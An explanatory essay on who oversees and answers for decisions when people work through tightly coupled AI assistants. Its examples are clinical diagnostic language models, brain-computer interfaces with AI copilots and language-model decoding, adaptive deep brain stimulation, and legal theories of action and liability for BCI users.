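# Who oversees a decision when human judgment runs through a tightly coupled AI assistant

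## What is an overseer, and what makes an AI assistant tightly coupled?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means making a person responsible for watching an AI system and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. Hospitals and software companies rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. Oversight is easiest when the person and the system do separate jobs, so the person can check the system's work. Many newer assistants make that separation less clear because they advise the person who has to judge them, write the first draft of the judgment, or carry out a movement jointly with their user.

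Suppose a physician must approve a diagnosis. Before she opens the patient's record, a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) condenses the record to a page, ranks the likely diagnoses and drafts the reasons for the top one. She reads the page, changes a phrase and signs. The decision is formally hers, but the system she is checking also selected the facts she read and the alternatives she weighed.

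Most of this already exists. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the record system of a European university hospital, which 1,028 people used over five months, mainly to find information and to help with documentation. Google's g-AMIE does more, though so far only with actors playing patients. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system interviews the patient by text chat, during which it must not give individual medical advice. It then writes a clinical note, with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician, who stays accountable for the result, sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side, edits the note and the message, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up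 consultation.

The transcript is the physician's best protection here because it lets her compare the note with what the patient wrote. But the AI chose the questions. Partway through the interview, it forms a provisional list of diagnoses and then asks questions that help distinguish them. If it never asks about a recent trip abroad, nothing on the physician's screen shows that the question was left out.

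### Oversight, in the loop and on the loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

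The word "deliberate" in this definition means that somebody has to assign the role and train the person for it; a bystander who happens to notice an error is not an overseer. The measure of oversight is harm avoided, so a signature that never changes an outcome counts for little. The definition doesn't specify where the overseer's judgment should come from. It allows for technological support, so a physician who reads an AI's summary to check the same AI's diagnosis could satisfy its wording. Whether she serves its purpose depends on how much independent judgment she still has after reading the summary.

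An overseer is a person who is responsible for noticing when an AI system goes wrong and is able to correct or stop it. A system may have several overseers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight (a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient), systemic oversight (an engineer watches for declining accuracy over many scans) and compliance oversight (an officer enforces rules and contracts). Coupling is mostly a problem for the radiologist, who works on the same image at the same time as the AI. The engineer can see patterns that no single case reveals, but usually too late to help the current patient.

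A human *in the loop* takes an active part in each decision, for instance by confirming or correcting the output before it takes effect. A human *on the loop* supervises a system that runs by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates both with clinical trials. When software proposes participants for a trial and a researcher reviews the selection, the researcher is in the loop. When software processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes on the ones it cannot handle, the person who receives them is on the loop. The paper adds a *human in command*, who holds final authority over the system, but its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions, which looks very much like a human in the loop.

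The phrase "in the loop" causes trouble partly because it has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces three. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplied feedback for training the system further. A person who clicks "approve" today may be doing all three jobs at once, and may be good at one without being good at the others.

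A Boston clinic had people in both positions. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients chatted with AMIE, the system from which g-AMIE derives, up to five days before an urgent care visit. A physician on the loop watched every chat live over a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt if, for example, the conversation could lead to clinical harm. A different clinician received the transcript, a summary and the AI's list of possible diagnoses, then saw the patient and made the decisions. Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems, but the clinic used it because the risk was high. This suggests that the term describes the supervisor's position without specifying the level of risk it suits.

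### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the AI advises and the person acts. The physician with her ranked diagnoses works this way, as does a radiologist whose software highlights a suspected bleed on a brain scan. Between the advice and the act, the person has a moment, however short, to disagree.

In another arrangement the person and the AI produce one action together, and that moment may disappear. The running example is a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands for a machine. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes one from the University of California, Los Angeles. The user wears a cap that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and a decoder translates the signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. A second AI system,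 the copilot, infers what the user is trying to do and helps to finish it. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cup on a table. From a coarse command such as "move forward", a camera image of the cup and the general knowledge that people drink from cups, a copilot could work out the goal and guide the hand. In the study's block-moving task, the user steers the arm, which picks up or puts down a block by itself once it comes within 2.54 centimetres of a suitable target, according to the supplement to the published version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025).

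Engineers call this shared control or shared autonomy, and it comes in degrees. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* defines shared control as combining the decoder's output with information from sensors in the surroundings. The sensors only inform the user at the lowest level, but help drive the device at higher levels. The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes a similar range, from users directing each movement through neural signals to users setting only the goal.

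Finally, an AI can help a person check another AI's work. In a hiring example from Gaube and colleagues, one system scores recorded job interviews, and a separate tool warns the hiring manager when poor audio or a high rate of transcription errors makes the score unreliable. Similarly, a developer might ask a second language model to review code that the first one wrote. In both cases AI is part of the oversight, and the person depends on one system to do the work and another to point out where the work is bad.

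Real products mix these arrangements. In g-AMIE, for example, the physician gets advice from a note that is also her most convenient tool for checking that advice.

### Why the user is often the overseer

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A developer might ask one to fix a bug in a program. The agent reads the files, plans a change, edits the code, runs the tests, and sometimes stops to ask permission. Mitchell and colleagues explain why it asks the user. Agents are built to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions they might take, and testing before release cannot cover them all. Somebody therefore has to judge the actions while the agent runs, and the user is the person present.

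Developers partly decide how much of that judging the user does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any point. A consultant comments on the agent's plans and results, but may have no direct way to take control. The approver and the observer are even less involved in the work. Feng and colleagues stress that a very capable agent can still have little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action. Users in the later roles do less of the task themselves, so they have less first-hand knowledge of what they are judging.

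Gaube and colleagues treat user and overseer as roles rather than individuals, so one person can hold both. A radiologist, for example, can use a diagnostic system and override it in the same minute. But the roles conflict, because the developer wants the fault fixed quickly as a user and ought to read every line as an overseer. Many people also become an agent's overseer by installing it and clicking "allow", so the "deliberate" part of the definition is often missing.

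### How tight is the coupling?

A person and an AI assistant are tightly coupled when they shape each other's output so quickly or continuously that their contributions are hard to separate. Five features help in judging how tight the coupling is.

Speed is the first factor in how tightly an assistant is coupled, because people need time to check its work. A physician can put a draft aside and reread the chart. The user of the robotic arm sees the copilot's contribution as movement already under way. A coding agent falls between these cases. It may pause for approval, but it generates plans and edits faster than anyone can properly read them.

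Who forms a view first also matters. A clinician who examines the patient before opening the AI's list can compare it with their own findings, while one who reads the list first is more exposed to automation bias, which means accepting an automated suggestion that other evidence shows to be wrong. In the Boston clinic, the clinician received the list before the visit. When that clinician was a resident, a doctor still in training, the senior physician who oversaw the final plan did not receive the transcript. The AI's suggestions could still reach the senior physician through a colleague who had read them.

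The share of words or lines of code that the person and the assistant each write is easy to count, but it can be a misleading guide to who made the decision. A physician who changes one word in a long AI-drafted note has written almost none of it, but she has decided the diagnosis if that word is "benign".

Whether each side adapts to the other is a question about feedback, and here engineers distinguish *open-loop* from *closed-loop* systems. An open-loop system acts, or records, without adjusting to the result. A closed-loop system measures a person's state or response, acts on it and adjusts to what happens next, without waiting for a separate command each time. An automated insulin pump does this when it reads blood sugar, gives a dose and reads again. The training of the UCLA decoder included both kinds. In the open-loop task the screen showed the name of a movement, such as "left leg",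 and the participant attempted it repeatedly for 20 seconds while the system recorded. In the closed-loop task the decoder moved a cursor live, the participant watched and responded, and the software kept updating the decoder. (The "loop" in "human in the loop" is a different one. A person can sit inside a closed-loop device as a source of signals and have no chance to approve anything.)

Last, can anyone tell the contributions apart afterwards? Version-control software can record which lines of a program a developer changed by hand, and a hospital could keep the AI's draft beside the signed note, but neither record shows what the person would have thought without the draft. The contributions are even harder to separate with the BCI. Engineers can log the decoded command and the copilot's correction separately, but the user was reacting to the combined movement they saw, so the copilot has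 already partly influenced each new command.

| Feature | BCI with an AI copilot | Physician using a language model | Developer supervising a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Tight: continuous, no pause for review | Loose: minutes to days | Medium: pauses for approval, but output outruns reading |
| Who forms a view first | Loose: the user intends, then the copilot infers | Tight when the draft comes before the examination | Medium: the developer sets the goal, the agent forms the plan |
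| Share of the output | Tight: both contribute to one movement | Medium: the AI drafts, the physician edits and decides | Medium: the agent writes most of the code, the developer directs and approves |
| Adaptation to each other | Tight: the decoder and the user adjust together | Loose within a single case | Medium: the agent revises after comments, the developer adjusts the requests |
| Telling contributions apart | Tight: logs separate the signals but not the influence | Medium: edits are visible, influence on thinking is not | Loose for the code, medium for the reasons behind it |

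These ratings are rough and depend on the product. The physician's column may make her assistant look more loosely coupled than it is. She has time and a paper trail, but a draft that arrives before she has examined the patient can shape her opinion however long she spends on it.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Suppose g-AMIE never asks a patient about a medicine, drafts the wrong diagnosis, and the physician signs it. The question "Who is responsible?" has three meanings here. *Causal* responsibility concerns what contributed to the harm, which includes the missing question, the signature, and perhaps the hospital's decision to allow a few minutes per case. *Moral* responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which usually depends on what a person knew, or should have known, and could have done. The physician may deserve little blame if nothing on the screen indicated the medicine,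 but she deserves more if the patient mentioned it in the transcript and she skipped the transcript. *Legal* responsibility concerns whom the law holds answerable, which can include someone who did nothing blameworthy, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

The three often fall to the same person, which is why people don't distinguish them in everyday speech. Tight coupling can separate them. In the arrangement that Vedadi and colleagues propose, the physician is accountable before any patient uses the system, however much of the reasoning the AI then supplies. Gaube and colleagues warn about a bad version of this, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. With the BCI, if the arm closes on the wrong cup, the user's own brain activity is among the causes, though the user may never have meant to pick up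 that cup.

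## How much of a brain-computer interface user's action comes from the machine?

Every BCI contributes something to its user's actions, because its software has to interpret a noisy recording of brain signals as "left", "right", or a word. It does so with assumptions that engineers built in or that it learned from data. Many recent devices also correct a movement, choose between possible sentences, or change brain activity itself.

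### From brain signal to action

A brain-computer interface first records signals from the brain. According to Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the skull and other tissue blur and weaken these signals before they reach an electroencephalography (EEG) cap like the one in the UCLA study. Electrodes implanted in the brain record a much clearer signal.

Software then reduces the recording to a few useful measurements, called features. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from two people with implants in speech areas of the brain. The features, taken every 20 milliseconds, included the number of electrical spikes above a threshold and the power of the signal in the frequency band where spikes occur.

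A decoder translates the features into a movement or a speech sound. UCLA's decoder combines a neural network, which finds patterns in the EEG, with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next movement from the previous ones and corrects the prediction with each new reading. This makes the cursor steadier, but even without a copilot, part of the cursor's motion at any moment comes from the filter's prediction.

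A decoder can also learn from eye movements, because people tend to look where they want a cursor to go and eye movements disturb an EEG recording. According to the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, the UCLA team guarded against this by showing training prompts such as "left leg" at random positions on the screen, so a decoder that relied on gaze would usually get the answer wrong. The team then tried to use the trained network's internal state to identify which of the eight positions a prompt had occupied, but could not do so reliably better than chance.

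Finally, the device moves a cursor or an arm, or produces text or speech, and the user sees or hears the result and adjusts. Both the user and the decoder learn from this feedback. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues review, 15 people practised controlling a BCI with imagined speech for five days, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 70%. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a speech implant whose decoder recalibrated itself in the background while its user talked at home. The review recommends limiting such updates with accuracy checks and explicit confirmation from the user, because small errors can build up and change what the device produces.

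### When a copilot shares the movement

In shared autonomy, the machine has its own estimate of where the user wants to go. A common way to combine the two is policy blending, which *SAPS* (2026) credits to the roboticists Dragan and Srinivasa. In its simplest form, the device executes a weighted average:

executed velocity = (1 − α) × user's velocity + α × copilot's velocity

The weight on the machine's command, α, ranges from 0, which gives the user full control, to 1, which gives the machine full control. Designers can fix the weight or let it vary. *SAPS* compares a 50/50 blend, a complete takeover by one side, and a weight that depends on how similar the user's and machine's commands are.

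Suppose a user steers a cursor straight to the right, with velocity (1, 0). The copilot estimates that the user wants a target further up, so it outputs a velocity of (0.6, 0.8). With equal weights, the cursor moves at (0.8, 0.4), about 27 degrees off the user's command. If the copilot had also output (1, 0), the cursor would have followed the user's command exactly. How much of a particular movement came from the machine therefore depends on both the weight and how far the two commands differ.

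Now suppose the user did want to go right, and the copilot keeps pushing towards the higher target. To move horizontally, the user has to steer down and to the right, at (0.6, −0.8). The blend is then (0.6, 0), which points right, as intended, but is slower than before. The log will contain a strong downward command from a user who never wanted to go down.

The UCLA study used two copilots. The cursor's copilot was a neural network trained through 1.2 million steps of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The robotic arm's copilot followed a simpler rule. The user steered the arm over the table while software set its height, lowering the gripper as it approached a block or a target. Once the gripper was close enough, the software took over and gripped or released the block, regardless of which way the user was steering.

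The team had first tried a rule that took the user's direction into account, using it in four of the paralysed participant's seven trials with a sequence of blocks. The arm twice reached a target but failed to put the block down there, and once picked up the wrong block. With a signal this noisy, following the decoded command more closely can make the device less likely to do what the user wants.

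The clearest evidence of the copilot's contribution comes from trials in which participants had to move one block to one target, with and without its help.

| Participant | Trials in each condition | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| First unimpaired participant | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Second unimpaired participant | 16 | 3 | 8 |
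| Third unimpaired participant | 32 | 12 | 30 |

The paralysed participant could not do the single-block task without the copilot, and even with it he failed in most trials. He did much better at moving four blocks in a given order. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 93% with the copilot, and UCLA Samueli reports that he finished in about six and a half minutes. The difference is probably partly because a single-block trial ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, whereas in the longer task he could pick up a misplaced block and try again. His ability to correct the arm may have mattered as much as the copilot's help.

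In the cursor task, the copilot raised the rate at which he hit targets 3.9-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for the unimpaired participants. These results come from four people whose brain signals the decoder could read well. The team also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day, but trying to move their legs didn't change their EEG enough for good control.

The man chose which block to move, since the arm gripped any available block it came close to and he had to steer it to the right one. The software decided when and how to grip the block. The task fails if either contribution is removed, so a statement like "the copilot did 70% of the work" has no clear meaning here. It makes more sense to ask which decisions each side made.

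Other systems divide the work differently. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a prosthetic wrist that uses a camera to turn the hand towards an object but leaves the final grasp to the user. In a drinking task that Wang and colleagues review, shared control of a robotic arm cut the average number of user commands from 28.9 to 9.4. In another of their examples, the robot plans the whole path but changes course when it detects an error-related potential, a response in the user's brain to something going wrong. This signal acts as a veto, but detection was only about 70% accurate in continuous use, so it could fail to stop an unwanted movement or interrupt one that the user was happy with.

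The machine's share can also grow while the brain signal stays the same. *Learning Residual Kinematic Corrections* (2026) describes software that learns to correct the movements a decoder produces. In tests on existing recordings, it reduced the error by about 40% without any additional brain data. The user would get a more accurate cursor, and all of the improvement would come from what the software had learned about likely movements.

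### When a language model chooses the words

Speech BCIs are for people who can no longer speak clearly, often because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The user tries to say a sentence, and the decoder estimates which speech sounds they attempted. Several sentences usually fit the signal, so a language model helps to pick one. The principle is Bayes' theorem:

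P(words given signal) ∝ P(signal given words) × P(words)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right measures how well the recording fits a sentence. The second measures how likely that sentence was before the recording, an estimate the model has learned largely from other people's text.

Suppose a user tries to say "I can bear it" (A), and the only other candidate is "I can't bear it" (B). The signal favours A by 0.6 to 0.4, but the language model favours B by 0.9 to 0.1 because B is the more common phrase. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 for A and 0.36 for B, so the probability of A falls to 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14, and the device says B. For the device to say A, the signal would have to favour it by more than 9 to 1.

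Engineers can adjust this balance. *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (2026) describes a published decoder that gives the signal's score a weight of 0.3. If we apply this weight as an exponent, as is usual in speech recognition, the signal's preference for A shrinks to about 0.53 against 0.47, and the final probability of A is only 0.11. A low weight makes sense, though, because the signal's score tends to be overconfident: it combines many short time steps as if each were independent evidence.

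Language models usually make speech BCIs more accurate. On one participant's recordings, Feng, Wang and colleagues' system got 5.2% of words wrong without an external language model and 1.6% with one. For the other participant, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 6.2%. But even the version without an external model uses part of Whisper, a speech recognition system that had already learned a great deal about which words follow which, so the higher error rates don't show how accurate the brain signal would be alone. The improvement is also a net figure, so the language model may have replaced some correct words with more common ones.

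A better test is to see how well the language model does without brain data. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) includes this comparison for recordings made from outside the skull. When a decoder processed several words together, adding its output to the language model gave results about as good as the language model alone, or worse, so the brain data contributed almost nothing useful. When the decoder processed each word separately, adding its output improved on the language model alone, and the improvement depended on having the right brain recording for each word. The brain signal helped most with verbs, while the language model was strong on function words such as "the" and "of".

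*Decoding the decoder* (2026) reports that choosing among candidate sentences reduced word errors from 25.6% to 19.4%, but only because the selection considered how well each candidate matched the brain signal as well as its language-model score. So implants don't simply produce fluent guesses.

Some details, however, are determined by the language model alone. In *LightBeam* (2026), a decoder for speech implants, a language model tries a full stop, a question mark and an exclamation mark at the end of each sentence and keeps the most probable one. The words alone therefore determine whether "you're leaving" comes out as a statement or a question, even if the user clearly intended one or the other.

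In ordinary conversation, only the user knows whether the device has made such a mistake. Researchers can check the output in a laboratory test because they told the participant what to say. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. When he had to say words shown on a screen, the device got over 99% of them right. In his own use, which came to 183,060 sentences, he rated 92% as at least mostly correct. The two figures measure different things, but the remaining 8% would be more than 14,000 sentences, and we know about those errors only because he judged the output himself.

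More people are starting to use such implants. Paradromics (2026), a company that makes one, announced in September that its first participant had chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone. The announcement quotes two messages that came out exactly as she intended, which is encouraging but doesn't give an error rate. In the same month, Quintet (2026), in *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words*, reported on the third participant in a speech trial by Neuralink, another implant company. How often language models change what users mean in daily life is still unknown, according to the review of speech implants. (Who owns decoded speech, and who is liable for it, are questions for the next section.)

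A chatbot can draft messages for a brain-computer interface user, not just fill in missing words. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* describes Bradford Smith, a Neuralink user with ALS who cannot speak and types with his implant. In 2025 he was using the chatbot Grok to draft his replies on the social media platform X. Futurism relays a concern from MIT Technology Review that this blurs the line between what Smith intends to say and what Grok suggests.

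The number of bits a user supplies is a rough measure of how little they need to contribute in this kind of arrangement. Choosing one of four drafts takes two bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers, however long the draft is. Picking a single word freely from the home-use implant's 125,000-word vocabulary can take up to 17 bits. Two bits may still be enough to make a reply the user's own if one draft says what they already wanted to say. The reply is less clearly theirs if they had none in mind and took the best one offered, but the message looks the same in both cases. A user who reads a draft before posting it at least has a chance to refuse it, which the user of the robotic arm often lacks.

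### When the device acts on the brain

The devices described so far read brain activity and add something to the output, whereas deep brain stimulation acts on the brain itself. A pulse generator sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted deep in the brain to relieve symptoms such as the slowness and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Conventional stimulation is constant, while adaptive stimulation is a closed loop in which the device also records brain activity and adjusts the pulses in response.

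The device needs a biomarker, a measurable sign of the patient's condition. Current systems use beta power, the strength of brain rhythms at 13 to 35 cycles per second, in a small region called the subthalamic nucleus. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* explains that high beta power goes along with slowness and rigidity, and that medication or effective stimulation reduces it. But beta power is an imperfect sign because beta activity also plays a role in normal movement and other behaviour, as *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* points out.

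*Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?* describes the simplest control rule, which has a single threshold. A clinician sets the threshold for each patient, and the device estimates beta power every 100 milliseconds. If the power stays above the threshold for a set time, usually 200 to 500 milliseconds, the device raises the stimulation over roughly another 250 milliseconds. Under a dual-threshold rule, the device increases stimulation when beta power is above an upper limit, reduces it when beta power is below a lower limit, and holds it steady in between.

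Nobody approves these adjustments one by one, and with a single threshold nobody could, because each takes less than a second. The clinician makes the human decisions earlier, by choosing the signal, the thresholds and the range of stimulation. The machine's contribution to an action is also harder to identify than with the UCLA arm, where an engineer can compare the user's decoded command with the final movement. A patient with adaptive stimulation who reaches for a glass gives the device no command. The stimulation makes the movement easier by changing the brain activity that produces it, so there is no command unaffected by the device to compare with the movement.

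As of April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved adaptive stimulation only for Parkinson's disease. The main evidence comes from the ADAPT-PD trial, which enrolled 68 people who already had constant stimulation. With adaptive stimulation, participants spent more time moving well without troublesome involuntary movements. But they knew which type of stimulation they were receiving, according to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, so their expectations may have influenced the results. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, adds that some smaller studies found adaptive stimulation better while others found the two about equal, and that long-term data are still limited.

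Researchers are also trying to match stimulation to what the patient is doing. *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease* describes an experimental system that uses patient-specific brain signals to adjust stimulation for walking. This ties the device more closely to the action, because it has to detect walking before it can support it.

An adaptive device can also respond to the wrong signal. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* followed eight patients who tried a commercial dual-threshold system at home. The group's overall well-being improved, and six patients chose to keep the adaptive mode. But electrical artefacts, meaning parts of the recording that don't come from the brain activity of interest, sometimes caused the device to adapt incorrectly, and clinicians had to reprogram it.

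## Who is responsible for what a brain-computer interface does?

Criminal law punishes people for what they do, so a prosecutor first has to identify an act. *Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) compares how two legal systems define an act. The US Model Penal Code, a model text for state criminal laws, defines it as a bodily movement and classes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep as involuntary. German legal scholars describe an act as a bodily movement controlled by the will. Under either definition, merely thinking about hitting somebody is not an act.

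The user of a brain-computer interface can hit somebody without moving a muscle. A court that applied the Model Penal Code word for word would find no act, even if the user did it on purpose. The court could not easily stretch the text to cover the case, because criminal courts may not punish anyone without a law that provides for it. A drone pilot who kills from another continent doesn't raise this problem, since the pilot's hand moves a joystick.

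### When does a BCI movement count as an act?

One solution is to treat some devices as parts of the body. Steinert and colleagues think courts could do this for "quasi-bodily" devices such as prosthetic limbs, but not for software or for machines that stand apart from the user. The results would be odd, because the same decoder could drive an arm fitted to the user's shoulder or an arm bolted to a table, and only a blow from the fitted arm would count as the user's act.

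Steinert and colleagues therefore propose expanding the definition of acts to include mental acts that affect the external world. This would cover a user who imagines moving a hand to steer a cursor, and one who selects a letter by concentrating on it while letters flash on a screen. It would not cover the use of a passive BCI, which only monitors the brain. For example, if a headset detects that a worker's attention is lapsing and stops a machine, the worker hasn't stopped it.

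Most philosophical theories of action allow such a change. On the most common theory, an event is an action if the person's intentions cause it in the right way, whether or not it involves muscles. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby holds that trying is itself the action, so a paralysed person who tries to move an arm has already acted.

But many devices do part of the work themselves, so Steinert and colleagues also ask how much control the user has. They distinguish *executory control* (starting a movement), *guidance control* (shaping it while it happens) and *veto control* (stopping it), and suggest that a movement can be the user's action if the user has executory or guidance control. The UCLA arm from the previous section is a mixed case, because the user steered it to a block but the software closed the gripper. Picking up the block could still be the user's action as a whole. Similarly,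 Steinert and colleagues note that driving from Paris to Rome is an action, even though the driver makes most of the movements automatically.

Steinert and colleagues see a grey area when a device predicts what the user wants and starts moving, and the user can only stop it. They doubt that merely being able to take control makes a movement the user's own action, though failing to stop it may be an omission. A user with only a veto is in much the same position as an overseer on the loop, who is responsible for what they let happen.

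Their proposal could threaten freedom of thought. Suppose someone has sexual thoughts about another person, who knows about them and is distressed. If the thinker could foresee the distress, the thoughts might also count as a mental act with an external effect, and the state could begin to punish thoughts. Lawmakers could avoid that result by limiting the law to effects that a device produces from recorded brain activity. But this would not protect a user whose speech implant says a private thought aloud.

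### Standard Sam and BCI Bob

Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020), in *When Thinking is Doing*, also want a broader legal definition of action, and they consider what should follow for blame. They begin with two men who each punch someone during a heated argument and then say they didn't mean to. Standard Sam uses his own arm, while BCI Bob uses a robotic one. To move it, Bob vividly imagines the movement he wants, and an algorithm predicts that movement from his brain activity.

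Rainey and colleagues judge responsibility by how much control a person had, whether they could foresee the result, and what they intended. Sam's excuse is weak on all three. People have so much control over their arms that we would believe him only in unusual circumstances, such as if he had a muscle spasm or if Alex crept up beside him while he was stretching.

Bob's excuse is harder to dismiss because he may have had a *distal intention*, a plan to hurt Alex later, without a *proximal intention*, an intention to act now. Bob controls his arm by imagining movements, so it may throw a punch when he is only imagining one, whereas an ordinary arm would stay still. Nobody knows exactly what changes in the brain when a plan turns into action, so engineers can't build a decoder that reliably waits for that change. Rainey and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly trained user will have limited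 control.

The punch could have come about in several ways, and each raises a different question about blame.

| What led to the punch | What Bob's blame depends on |
|---|---|
| Bob decided to punch Alex, and the device decoded this correctly | The same things as Sam's |
| Bob chose to picture the punch but never decided to throw it | Whether he knew that picturing it could move the arm |
| The image came into his mind unbidden | Whether he should have kept the arm switched on during a quarrel |
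| The decoder mistook some other brain signal for a command | How often he knew this to happen |
| The arm had a mechanical fault | Whether he had ignored signs of it |

In most of these rows Bob had less control over the punch than Sam had, which is a reason to blame him less for it. But Bob also knows that his control is partial, and knowingly using an unreliable device near other people may be reckless, so the arm's unreliability can also make him more to blame for using it. Rainey and colleagues draw a comparison with an untrained driver, whom we can't fairly criticise for choosing the wrong gear but can criticise for driving at all.

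Rainey and colleagues resolve this tension by asking whether the user needs the device. Necessary Nina has a disability and relies on a brain-controlled wheelchair in everyday life, while Recreational Rick uses one for fun. Each accidentally injures a bystander. Rainey and colleagues blame Rick more because he could easily have avoided the risk. For Nina, they borrow the idea of "reasonable adjustment" from UK employment law, which requires employers to adapt a workplace to a disabled person's needs. People judging her accident should similarly take into account that she had no better way to get around.

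Nina isn't automatically excused. If the chair malfunctioned, or if she saw the bystander but could not correct the chair's course in time, Rainey and colleagues consider her blameless. If steering took so much of her attention that she missed the bystander, she may be responsible, and the right response may be more training. If she failed to consider the chance of a collision before setting off, she is responsible.

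The distinction between need and recreation is persuasive for accidents, but it doesn't settle Bob's case. Even if Bob needs his arm as much as Nina needs her wheelchair, we would still want to know whether he meant to hit Alex. Rainey and colleagues set aside deliberate crimes, which they say courts should presumably treat like any other crime. To do that, a court would have to be able to tell which row of the table applied to the case.

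### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a *responsibility gap*, in which a harm seems to call for blame but no person meets the usual conditions for it. We normally hold a machine's operator or maker responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that changes its behaviour as it learns can do things neither could have predicted, so he thought it would be unjust to blame either.

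A BCI with a learning decoder seems to fit this description. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre gives a deliberately extreme example: someone sends a brain-controlled robot out for groceries and frames the goal so carelessly that the robot mows down 40 people at the deli counter. The user neither intended the harm nor physically carried it out, so the guilty mind and guilty act that criminal law usually requires both appear to be missing.

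Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Legal liabilities of BCI-users*, tested this worry by applying general legal principles, mainly from European civil-law systems, to typical situations of BCI use. They found that existing principles usually identify someone responsible, and that this will usually be the user, even if a computer controlled the harmful movement and had taught itself how. The user doesn't have to foresee the particular accident, because using a machine that can be expected to behave unpredictably can be enough for negligence or recklessness. The owner of the grocery robot could be liable for sending it into a crowded shop with a careless instruction.

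This answer works better for Rick, who can avoid the risk by walking, than for Nina, who could avoid it only by staying at home. Negligence normally means failing to take reasonable care, and it is hard to say that a trained user fails to take care just by using a wheelchair she needs.

Bublitz and colleagues also concede that it may be impossible to find out whether the person or the device started a movement. Suppose Nina's wheelchair lurches into a bystander, and its log shows that the decoder detected "forward" half a second earlier. The decoder may have picked up a real command, or a stray thought or burst of noise that resembled one. Nina may not know which it was either, since people can feel in control of a BCI that isn't responding to them.

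This doubt would help Nina in a criminal trial, but in a negligence claim it could leave the injured bystander with no compensation. Bublitz and colleagues favour *strict liability* in tort law, the part of civil law that covers compensation for harm. Someone who is strictly liable has to pay whether or not they were at fault, so the bystander would not have to prove what was going on in Nina's mind.

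They also suggest reconsidering liability for negligence when a BCI restores a lost ability, partly with the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in mind. This would not help Nina much if she were strictly liable, because strict liability doesn't depend on negligence. She might escape a conviction and still owe damages she can't afford. Compulsory insurance, which many countries already require for cars, could pay the bystander without ruining her.

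The review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* reports that most BCI researchers in one survey also held users responsible for the actions and messages they produce with a BCI. According to the editorial *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2021), a German survey found strong support for the same view, but BCI users themselves apparently tend to deny responsibility for actions that fail or cause harm. They may be making excuses, or they may know best how often the device does something they didn't want. Heise's *Brain-Computer Interface*, a German news report, describes the legal situation as incomplete.

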